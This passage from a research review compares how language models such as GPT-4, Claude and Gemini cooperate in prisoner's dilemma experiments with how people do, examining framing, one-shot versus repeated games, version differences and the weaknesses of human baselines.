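The rest of GPT-4's explanation is weaker because it omits the 10 points for defecting against a cooperator. It compares only the 5 points for mutual cooperation, the 3 for mutual defection and the 2 for cooperating alone. Without the 10-point payoff, there is no temptation to defect and hardly any dilemma.

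Lorè and Heydari warn that such explanations may not match the process that produced the choice. They collected the explanations separately, for only a few examples. The phrase "one-time event" also appears in the prompt, so GPT-4 may have generated its argument from that phrase.

### Allies and competitors

Lorè and Heydari did not test people. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) allows a closer comparison with people because it used payoffs and frames from an earlier human experiment by Engel and David Rand. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses in June 2023 and had 200 pairs of GPT-3.5 and 200 pairs of GPT-4 play the sequential version of the game under each frame. T, R, P and S were 28, 20, 8 and 0 cents, so K was 0.43.

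In the neutral frame, the model was "together with another participant". In the second frame, the two had a common enemy, whom they could deter by cooperating. In the third, they were competing sellers, and cooperation meant keeping prices high and sharing a monopoly profit.

The models knew from the start that they would play ten rounds with the same partner, whereas the people in the earlier experiment played only once. For the first round, Engel and colleagues report ranges based on statistical tests in steps of ten percentage points.

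| | GPT-3.5, first round | GPT-4, first round | GPT-3.5, all ten rounds | GPT-4, all ten rounds | People, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80–90% | Above 90% | 97% | 99.5% | 74% |
| Common enemy | 60–80% | 80–90% | 86% | 76% | 77% |
| Competition | 50–70% | 50–70% | 77% | 41% | 57% |

Over ten rounds, the competition frame lowered GPT-4's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Engel and colleagues conclude that models may respond to framing more strongly than people do. The first round is a fairer comparison, and there GPT-4's rate fell by between 20 and 50 points and GPT-3.5's by between 10 and 40. GPT-4 still appears somewhat more sensitive to framing than people, but GPT-3.5 may not be. The human figures are also imprecise, with the same tests putting people's cooperation rate between 60% and 90% in the neutral frame and between 40% and 70%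 in the competition frame.

The common enemy made no significant difference to people, while over ten rounds it lowered cooperation in both models.

As in Lorè and Heydari's study, the frames differed in more than the story. The neutral prompt ends with a question about how many cents the model gives to the other player, which may encourage giving. The question in the competition prompt is only about which option the model chooses.

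### Does GPT-4 dislike competition or collusion?

In the competition prompt, two cooperating sellers "successfully exploit customers". A model trained to avoid harm might defect to protect the customers, in which case its low cooperation rate would not indicate selfishness.

Engel and colleagues tested seven further frames, and their results support this explanation for GPT-4. They classed three frames as conflicts: the market, a war between two countries and a government tender in which two firms could agree on a high price. Their regressions imply that GPT-4 cooperated 59.2% of the time on average in these three and 37.2% in the tender. Since the rate in the market was 41.2%, the rate in the war frame must have been about

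3 × 59.2 − 41.2 − 37.2 = 99%

GPT-4 almost always cooperated in the war frame, where cooperating meant not attacking, but did so less than half the time when it meant overcharging a customer or a government. The tender also made the gains from cooperation uncertain, which could partly explain the low cooperation rate there.

GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation. The same calculation gives 55% in the war frame, less than its 77% in the market.

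### GPT-4 with a human partner

In August 2023, Engel and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with each of 304 people in Cologne. GPT-4 always moved first and was told that its partner was human. The people knew they were playing with an AI. GPT-4's rates below come from a straight line that the researchers fitted to its choices over the ten rounds, so its first-round rates are approximate.

| | GPT-4, first round | GPT-4, all ten rounds | People, first round |
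|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 52% | 59% |
| Common enemy | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Competition | 72% | 54% | 56% |

The competition frame had no significant effect on either side. The common-enemy frame raised GPT-4's cooperation with people, although it had lowered GPT-4's cooperation with another copy of itself. A framing effect measured between two copies of a model is therefore a poor guide to how the model will treat people.

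GPT-4's average cooperation rate in the neutral frame was 99.5% with a copy of itself and about half that with people. The partners' behaviour caused some of the difference, because about four in ten people defected in the first round and GPT-4 responded by defecting later. The description of the partner may also have contributed. In the neutral frame, people who defected in the first round earned 102 cents over the whole game, compared with 169 for those who cooperated. Because early cooperation could increase later earnings, people's 59% cooperation rate in the first round isn't a one-shot rate.

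### How a lead over people can reverse

Suppose a model cooperates g points more often than people under one wording, and a second wording lowers the model's rate by a points and the people's rate by b. The new gap is

g − (a − b)

A change in wording makes the model cooperate less than people if it lowers the model's cooperation rate more than theirs, by a margin larger than the model's original lead. Under the neutral wording, GPT-4 cooperated 99.5% of the time, averaged over ten rounds, compared with 74.3% for people, a lead of 25.2 points. The competition wording lowered GPT-4's rate by 58.3 points and people's by 17.0, which left GPT-4 16.1 points below people. Whether a researcher using only one of these wordings would report that GPT-4 cooperates more or less than people therefore depends on which one they used.

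However, that reversal comes from comparing GPT-4's cooperation rate over ten rounds with people's rate in a single game. In the first round of the competitive frame, GPT-4 cooperated between 50% and 70% of the time, from 7 points less than people to 13 points more. Its lead over people was probably smaller than in the neutral frame, but these data aren't enough to establish that it reversed. GPT-4 might also have cooperated less in a true one-shot game.

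Lorè and Heydari's results suggest a reversal more strongly, since GPT-4's rates of 0% in the business scene and 99% in the friendship scene fall on either side of any plausible human rate. But the human baseline of 29% or 40% comes from neutral instructions, and people would probably also cooperate more with a friend than with a rival chief executive. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people played the same dilemma differently depending on whether its name referred to Wall Street or to a community. The gap would still reverse if people cooperated at least occasionally in the business scene and less than 99% of the time in the friendship scene, which seems very likely.

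Models may shift more than people because each model's 300 answers come from a single system. If a new wording changes which answer is more likely, most of the 300 can change at once. In a group of people, some would cooperate under almost any wording and others under almost none, so a new wording changes the choices of only those in between.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test of one-shot play in different words comes from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*. They had GPT-5.1 write 490 prisoner's dilemmas as stories about risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, played both sides of each story. These are the results for eight of them:

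| | Cooperated on both sides | Defected on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 32% |

The remaining 21% of cases are split decisions or unusable answers. If all of them were split, the average cooperation rate for a single choice would be 47% + 21%/2, or about 58%.

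When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, both players defected in 91% of games on average. Both can therefore have cooperated in at most 9% of games, compared with 47% when the stories were included. Tewolde and colleagues also found little cooperation in a dilemma without a story, but they told the models to maximise their points.

Adding numerical payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect. Across the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, the share of choices with the best joint outcome fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Some models therefore seem to react to seeing a payoff table, and others mainly to the story.

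In these stories, the two players' choices often affect outsiders, such as people who might lose their jobs or die in a war. A model that cooperates may be protecting those people rather than the other player. The bare payoffs don't include outsiders, so the two versions differ in what is at stake as well as in wording.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, changed the wording but kept the consequences the same, in a different game. Everyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B survive only if about half or more of all voters choose B. One wording stated that choosing A guarantees survival. The other stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B, and left the reader to infer that A is safe. Across 82 models, the share of B votes rose from 4.3% with the first wording to 68.8% with the second. The Claude models chose B in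 none of their 210 valid answers to the first wording and in all 200 to the second. DeepSeek's share rose only from 25% to 35%. Voting A gains nothing at the others' expense, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and these percentages can't be used as cooperation rates for one.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told each model how similar it was to its partner in a prisoner's dilemma. When they described the same relation in terms of difference instead, Claude defected consistently and Gemma almost stopped cooperating, but Gemini and GPT hardly changed.

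Describing a game differently doesn't always change behavior much. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described a repeated public goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3's average contribution stayed at about 94% of its tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama, although the share of free riders among its players fell from 69% to 46%.

None of these newer studies gave the same wordings to people. The evidence can therefore show that framing changes how often models of 2025 and 2026 cooperate, but not whether it changes their rates more than people's. Engel and Rand already used their frames with people, so a researcher could easily start by running those frames on a current model with a single round.

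## Model versions and repeated games: what first and last rounds show

Affonso's comparison of recent models, the largest, uses repeated games, most of them ten rounds long. The students in Dal Bó's study cooperated much more in the first round of a four-round game than in one-shot games, but their last-round cooperation matched the one-shot level on average. With language models, even last-round cooperation can differ greatly from one-shot cooperation.

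### With and without a next round

Pal and colleagues gave five models the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in two prompts. The first described the opening of a game "over several rounds". The second described a single game and said there would be no further interaction with the other agent. They ran each prompt 50 times. They also had every pair of models, including copies of the same model, play one game with an announced length of ten rounds.

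| | One-shot game | First of several rounds | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | Always cooperated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 82% | Always cooperated |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | Always cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 100% | Never cooperated |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | Always cooperated |

For these payoffs, the earlier estimates of human one-shot cooperation were 41% and 31%. Four of the five models cooperated less than that in the one-shot game, and Llama cooperated more. A researcher who had only the first-round rates from the repeated games would have concluded that all five were far more cooperative than people.

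The last round is no better as a substitute for the one-shot game. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round of every ten-round game but never in the one-shot game. By the last round, their partners had cooperated nine times in a row, so the two models may have been reciprocating or just continuing the pattern. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and it also defected in the one-shot game.

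The letter L meant cooperation in both prompts, so a preference for L can't explain the drop from 100% to 0%. The size of the drop is less certain. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, so a fall in GPT-4o's probability of cooperating from 60% to 40% would have produced nearly the same results. GPT-5's result is clearer because its settings allowed its answers to vary. They split 27 to 23 in another situation, but it never cooperated in 50 one-shot games.

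Even a small chance of a second round seems to be enough for most of these models. When the prompt said that the game would end after each round with a probability of one half, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, and GPT-5 did so 49 times out of 50. Gemini did so less than half the time. Such a game lasts two rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a player can expect:

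- 2 × 3 = 6 points from always cooperating
- 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 points from always defecting

So cooperation earns only as much as defection against a partner who punishes as harshly as possible, and less against a more forgiving one.

Most models' opening moves hardly depended on the payoffs either. In the most extreme dilemma that Pal and colleagues tried, T, R, P and S were 19, 10, 9 and 0, and K was 0.05. Mutual cooperation earned each player only one point more than mutual defection. Claude and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so in 48 of 50 games. Gemini, again the exception, cooperated first in 5 of 50.

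These results strengthen the suspicion that Li and Shirado's prompt raised cooperation by leaving open whether the game would continue. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with that prompt but never when Pal and colleagues ruled out future interaction, even though the payoffs in the Pal study favoured cooperation slightly more. The temperature and much of the wording also differed between the two studies.

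### Dal Bó's experiment with models as students

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models on an adapted version of Dal Bó's experiment. They cast each model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and kept Dal Bó's system of changing partners. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 100, 65, 35 and 10 points, so K was 0.33.

Two of the treatments were one-shot games described in different words. One prompt stated that each match would last one round, and the other stated that the probability of a further round was zero.

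| | One round announced | Zero chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7, with thinking | 25% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the six | 16% | 33% |
| People | 10% | 9% |

People cooperated almost equally often under the two descriptions, but Claude 3.5 cooperated more than twice as often under the second as under the first. Zheng and colleagues suspect that any mention of possible future rounds encourages the models to cooperate, however likely those rounds are. The models' average rose only from 33% to 38% when the chance of another round went from zero to one half, and it stayed at 38% when the chance was three quarters. People's cooperation rose from 9% to 27% and then to 38%.

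The column for one announced round gives the fairer comparison with people. In that column, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than people, while GPT-4o and both Claude models cooperated at two to four times the human rate. Each model made only about 32 decisions per treatment, too few to tell whether DeepSeek-V3's rate differs from the human rate.

The human rate of 10% comes from students who had already practised the game. In half of Dal Bó's sessions, students cooperated with their first partner 26.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 cooperated.

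Both models had cooperated at least 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's experiment, where K was also 0.33. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models for a reason before each choice and assigned them the role of a student, so the announced single round is only one possible cause of the difference.

### What goes into an average of 71.5%

Affonso reports average cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages can't be compared with people's cooperation rates in one-shot games, even if 37% were the right human figure.

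The article's table lists only four of the ten games behind each average as prisoner's dilemmas. Three are public goods games, and the others include splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of people go. A chart labels the same 71.5% as a prisoner's dilemma rate, so it isn't entirely clear which games that figure covers.

The opponents are a bigger problem. In the prisoner's dilemmas, every model played 13 simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and tit for tat. A model that stops cooperating with a defector will have a lower average cooperation rate than it would against more cooperative partners, even if it always cooperates in the first round.

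Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example. It played 72 games of ten rounds and cooperated in all 72 first rounds. After that, it cooperated in 92.8% of the 469 rounds that followed an opponent's cooperation and in 4.5% of the 179 that followed a defection. Its average is therefore

(72 + 0.928 × 469 + 0.045 × 179) / 720 = 0.72

Suppose it had responded in the same way to different opponents:

- If they had always cooperated, its average would have been 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 92.8% = 94%.
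- If they had always defected, its average would have been 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 4.5% = 14%.

The same model could thus score far above 37% or far below it, depending on the programs that the researcher chose as opponents.

The choice of opponents also affects comparisons between models. Nine large models played only against fixed programs, while 16 mostly smaller ones also played against each other and against copies of themselves. As a result, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for opponents of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Haiku's cooperation rate averaged 39.8%. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents and kept its own response rates, it would have averaged about 52%, narrowing the gap between the two models from 32 points to 19. This is a rough estimate, because programs such as tit for tat defect partly in response to the model's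 own moves.

### From one version to the next

The opponent's moves can't affect a model's first-round choice, because the model hasn't seen any of them yet. Affonso lists round-by-round cooperation rates for only nine models, but reversing the calculation above gives approximate first-round rates for the others. For Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, this method reproduces the published rates to within a percentage point. Rates marked "about" in this table are calculated this way.

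| | Ten-round average | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | about 90% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | about 68% | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | about 16% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | about 14% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 90% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | about 60% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | about 87% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 13% | 1% |
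| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | about 33% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | about 100% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | about 66% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 57% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though part of this may be because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Among models of the same size, first-round cooperation still fell sharply, from about 90% to 68% and then 16% for Mini models, and from about 14% to 2% for Nano models.

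The article also warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That figure can't be right, because defection rose from 49.7% to 93.7% of choices, which is less than double.

First-round cooperation rose in Google's Flash models, the opposite direction, from 13% to 33% and then to about 100%. Neither company's trend holds for all its models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated on average about twice as often as GPT-5.3. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Someone choosing an agent would need to test the exact version rather than rely on the company's name.

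The large models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so it is hard to say how any one of them treats a particular opponent. This matters less for the first round, where all the opponents look the same. Opus 4.6 cooperated in all 72 of its first rounds, which would be very unlikely if its general first-round rate were below 95%.

Affonso tested no people on these games. The closest human figures come from shorter games in other studies, where 34.6% of Dal Bó's students cooperated in the first round of four and 45% of MobLab students cooperated in the first round of five. People cooperate more in the first round when games are longer, so the human rate for ten rounds is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be near 100%. The larger Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash therefore probably cooperate more than people in the first round of repeated games, while the GPT-5 Mini and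 Nano models clearly cooperate less.

By the same calculation, Llama 3.3 70B opened with cooperation only about 26% of the time in these games. It had opened with cooperation every time for Pal and colleagues, who always used L for cooperation and listed it first. Affonso randomised both the letters and their order. A preference for L or for the first option may therefore explain part of Llama's perfect cooperation in the one-shot game. It can't explain all of it, because Llama opened with L only 11 times out of 50 when the prompt told it to exploit the other agent.

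### What a last round can reveal

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the 61 tenth rounds. Affonso interprets this as building a reputation and then exploiting it. A player with that plan would have no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, where there are no later rounds in which to benefit from a good reputation. In Cobben and colleagues' one-shot stories, Gemini 3 Pro likewise cooperated on both sides only 9% of the time.

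Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of games in the tenth and last round. Affonso puts the usual human rate in the last round at 10% to 20%. The 57% includes games against programs that had just defected, and Opus almost never cooperated in those. If its opponents defected as often in the ninth round as they did on average, Opus cooperated in about three quarters of the last rounds in which its partner had just cooperated.

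Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may instead not reason backwards from the end of the game. Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward reasoning, though, because it earns more points whatever the partner does. So a model that cooperates in that round either missed the dominant strategy or is optimizing for something besides its own points.

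Last-round cooperation doesn't show how a model would treat a stranger. Much of Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation may depend on how its partner has behaved, so it might defect in a one-shot game, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. A last-round cooperation rate near zero is more informative, because a model that defects even against a partner who has cooperated throughout will probably defect against a stranger too, as GPT-5 did.

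### A new partner in every round

Gao and Raffo used stranger matching to compare five small open models with people from an experiment that Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so K was 0.50. People cooperated about half as often with changing partners (28.5%) as with a fixed one.

None of the models showed a comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon's stayed above 87%. Phi and Llama cooperated more when the partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

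These rates are poor evidence that the models are generous to strangers. The prompt's instructions to act as a human of limited strategic ability and to maximise points may conflict. With these payoffs, cooperating earns one point less than defecting, whatever the partner does. Qwen always cooperated with changing partners and so gave up 100 points, despite being instructed to maximise points. It may have misread the game or preferred the letter B, which stood for blue, the cooperative option.

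Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change, but paired it with an agent without memory that ran on the same model. The human subjects had met other people, some of whom defected. Each model also played only one run of 100 rounds per condition, so we can't tell how much Phi's 50% would vary between runs.

The partner without memory may be closer to a one-shot player than the model being tested, because it could not refer to any earlier round. Its cooperation rate can be estimated from the points. With these payoffs, a player earns one point for each of its own defections and three for each time the partner cooperates. Phi earned 248 points in 100 rounds. If it defected in 50 of them, its partner must have cooperated in

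(248 − 50) / 3 = 66 rounds

A cooperation rate of 66% is higher than both earlier estimates for people at these payoffs (51% and 31%), but a preference for the letter B could have inflated it.

GPT-4 showed a similar reversal in an earlier experiment. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate people in groups of eight. Each player chose once per round, and in the main comparison the benefit to a partner was six times the cost of providing it. People in the original experiment cooperated more when they kept the same neighbours, but GPT-4 cooperated more when players met at random. GPT-3.5 did not sustain cooperation even with fixed neighbours.

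Changing partners reduced cooperation less in these models than in people, yet three of the models that Pal and colleagues tested always defected when the prompt said there would be "no further interaction". This may be because a prompt for stranger matching still describes a game of many rounds. If a model cooperates mainly because the prompt mentions further rounds, telling it that its partner will change may have little effect. This is only a guess, since the two kinds of experiment used different models, but giving both prompts to the same model would test it.

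### One-shot results for models of 2026

The newest one-shot rates come from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, published in August 2026. Eight of its nine models defected essentially every time in an ordinary one-shot dilemma: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Only the much older GPT-4o mixed its choices. Ten answers per model are too few to rule out occasional cooperation by one of the eight, but enough to rule out rates like those of the chatbots in the MobLab study.

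Two of these models also appear in the table of repeated games, where Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in about 100% of first rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 66%. The payoffs and prompts differed, but the contrast resembles the one Pal and colleagues found within a single experiment.

An instruction to seek points might explain some of this defection. Tewolde and colleagues, whose one-shot result the study reproduces, had told their models to maximise their own points, and the new prompt may have included the same instruction. When Pal and colleagues added a similar instruction, "Maximize your own number of points", to their repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each went from opening with cooperation in at least 41 of 50 trials to never doing so. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time.

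The original prompt already specified that the final reward was the total number of points, so the extra sentence added no new information about the game. Always defecting is also a questionable way to maximise points in a repeated game, because it forfeits the gains from cooperating with a partner who plays tit for tat.

However, the instruction probably doesn't fully explain one-shot defection. Pal and colleagues left it out of their one-shot prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still never cooperated.

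Some of the newest models cooperate in a one-shot game if the prompt gives them a selfish reason to. The main experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its decisions were to its partner's. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

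Many of the models' written explanations treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Suppose Aya reasons this way about Ken, with a score of b:

- By giving, she expects 200b yen.
- By keeping, she expects 100 yen, because Ken keeps in either case.

Aya earns more by giving if b is above one half. Giving for this reason isn't generosity, and the explanations rarely mentioned the two players' joint welfare. The argument is also controversial, because Aya's choice doesn't cause Ken's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, cooperating 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

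The models tested were all available by August 2026, and most were smaller or cheaper versions. Average cooperation in the repeated games doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, so larger or later models could have quite different one-shot cooperation rates.

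## What the studies share, where they differ and how far they can be trusted

Most of the newest models defect in a bare one-shot dilemma, while many chatbots of 2023 and 2024 cooperated more than 90% of the time. The table lists the main comparisons. An empty cell repeats the one above it, and a dash marks a missing detail. The gap is the model's cooperation rate minus people's, in percentage points. "Est." marks rows where the researchers tested no people, so the human figures are two estimates for the same payoffs, one from Charness and colleagues' rates and one from Mengel's regression.

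| Study | Model and version | T, R, P, S (K) | Options | Partner in the prompt | One-shot? | Model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | Six sets (0.38–0.75) | 1, 0 | Other participants | Yes, first mover | 97% | 30% | +67 |
| | o3-mini, o4-mini | | | | | 0–2% | 30% | −30 to −28 |
| Bauer and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | – | – | A person | Yes, second mover after cooperation | 93% | 47% | +46 |
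| | GPT-3.5 | | | | | 65% | 47% | +18 |
| Polachek and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 300, 200, 100, 0 and multiples (0.33) | A, B | Another participant | Yes, but three per query | 59–61% | 45% | +14 to +16 |
| | GPT-4.0, DeepSeek-R1 | | | | | 6–8% | 45% | −39 to −37 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 100, 65, 35, 10 (0.33) | – | Changing partners | Stranger matching | 13–38% | 10% | +3 to +28 |
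| | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | | | | | 0% | 10% | −10 |
| Cera Palatsi and colleagues, 2025 | Mistral 7B | 11–15, 10, 5, 0–4 (0.33–0.71) | A, B in random roles | The other player | Yes | About 39% or more | 29% | About +10 or more |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | | | | | Below about 42% | 29% | +13 at most |
| Mei and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 700, 400, 300, 0 (0.14) | Push, pull | – | First of five rounds | 92% | 45% | +47 |
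| | GPT-3.5, 1 March 2023 | | | | | 77% | 45% | +32 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 | | | | People: first of five rounds | 94–100% | 45% | +49 to +55 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | | | | | 60% | 45% | +15 |
| Gao and Raffo, 2026 | Qwen, Gemma, Falcon | 4, 3, 1, 0 (0.50) | Blue, yellow | Changing opponents | 100 rounds | 87–100% | 28.5% | +59 to +72 |
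| | Phi | | | | | 50% | 28.5% | +22 |
| Engel and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, neutral wording | 28, 20, 8, 0 (0.43) | Cents to give | Another participant | Models: first of ten rounds | Above 90% | 74% | Above +16 |
| | GPT-4, competition wording | | Pricing options | A rival seller | | 50–70% | 57% | −7 to +13 |
| Brookins and DeBacker, 2024 | GPT-3.5, March or June 2023 | – | A, B | The other player | Yes | 65% | 37% | +28 |
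| Affonso, 2026 | 25 models | Ten different games | Random letters | Another player | Mostly ten rounds | 1.5–71.5% | 37% | −36 to +35 |
| Li and Shirado, 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3, Claude 3.7 with and without thinking | 300, 200, 100, 0 (0.33) | Option A, Option B | – | Left open | 95–100% | 26–34% est. | +61 to +74 |
| | o1, Gemini and Qwen3 with thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | | | | | 0–16% | 26–34% est. | −34 to −10 |
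| Lorè and Heydari, 2024 | GPT-4 | 10, 5, 3, 2 (0.25) | C, D | A friend | Yes | 99% | 29–40% est. | +59 to +70 |
| | GPT-4 | | | Another chief executive | | 0% | 29–40% est. | −40 to −29 |
| Pal and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | 5, 3, 1, 0 (0.40) | L, R | Another agent | Yes | 100% | 31–41% est. | +59 to +69 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | | 0–16% | 31–41% est. | −41 to −15 |
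| Tewolde and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen | 3, 2, 1, 0 (0.33) | – | – | Yes | Under 2% on average | 26–34% est. | −34 to −24 |

The table leaves out Cobben and colleagues' stories about AI risk and the nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* because neither study has a human cooperation rate to subtract from the models' rate.

### Above, near and below people

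Standard chatbots released before 2025 mostly cooperated more than people, often by more than 30 percentage points, but there were exceptions. GPT-4 kept its money in a game played for yen and defected when cast as a chief executive. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's study, and GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' study.

In a few rows the model and human rates are close, but that may be coincidence. For example, GPT-3.5's average in the Japanese game combines a very high rate in the first game with a very low one in the third.

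Reasoning models, and most models released since early 2025, cooperated less than people when the prompt gave only the payoffs and ruled out later rounds. The human rate used to judge the latest of these models is an estimate. Claude 3.7 and o4-mini, both from early 2025, are among the newest models that anyone has compared with people who played for the same payoffs.

The first ten rows come closest to a fair comparison, because people and models faced the same or similar payoffs and had no later round with the same partner. The gaps in these rows still range from +67 to −39 points. The two rows from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues are especially useful because GPT-4o and OpenAI's small reasoning models received the same prompt and were compared with the same human rate. A different human rate would move both gaps by the same amount, so the models would still differ by at least 95 points.

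### Borrowed human baselines

In the human experiments covered so far, one-shot cooperation ranged from about 7%, among Dal Bó's students with their tenth partner, to 77%, among people Engel and Rand gave a common enemy. A model that cooperates 95% of the time is above all of these groups, and a model that never cooperates is below them. For models this extreme, a badly chosen human baseline can distort the size of the gap but not change whether the model or people cooperate more.

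When a model's cooperation rate is in the middle, whether it cooperates more than people can depend on the human baseline. GPT-3.5's rate of 65%, for example, is below the 74% of people who cooperated under Engel and Rand's neutral wording. Affonso's comparison has the same weakness, because most of the 25 averages lie between 7% and 77%.

### Imaginary money

Most of the human subjects could earn money. Researchers can't pay a model, so they can make the incentives equal only by having people play for imaginary money too, as most MobLab students did. None of the studies in the table compares paid and unpaid people in the same one-shot game.

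Research on stake size is only weak evidence about the effect of payment, and its results conflict. Polachek and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment by Aranoff and Tedeschi in which 216 subjects defected more often at higher stakes. They also cite John List's 2006 analysis of the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, where stakes had no important effect. If real money makes people more selfish, unpaid people would cooperate more than the paid people in the table, so the positive gaps would shrink and the negative ones would grow.

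The human and model studies also differ in whether cooperation benefits anyone. A student in Nottingham who cooperated increased another participant's earnings, but when a model cooperates in a one-shot prompt, usually nobody receives anything, even if the prompt describes payoffs.

### A person, a machine or nobody in particular

People in the human experiments nearly always played with other people. The prompts for models describe their partner as a participant, a friend, an agent or just "the other player". The difference matters because people often cooperate less with machines, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty.

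The best evidence from one-shot games is *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each person played a single game for real money, with either a human or an AI agent. The agent was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

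| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Second mover in a trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Second mover in a trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |

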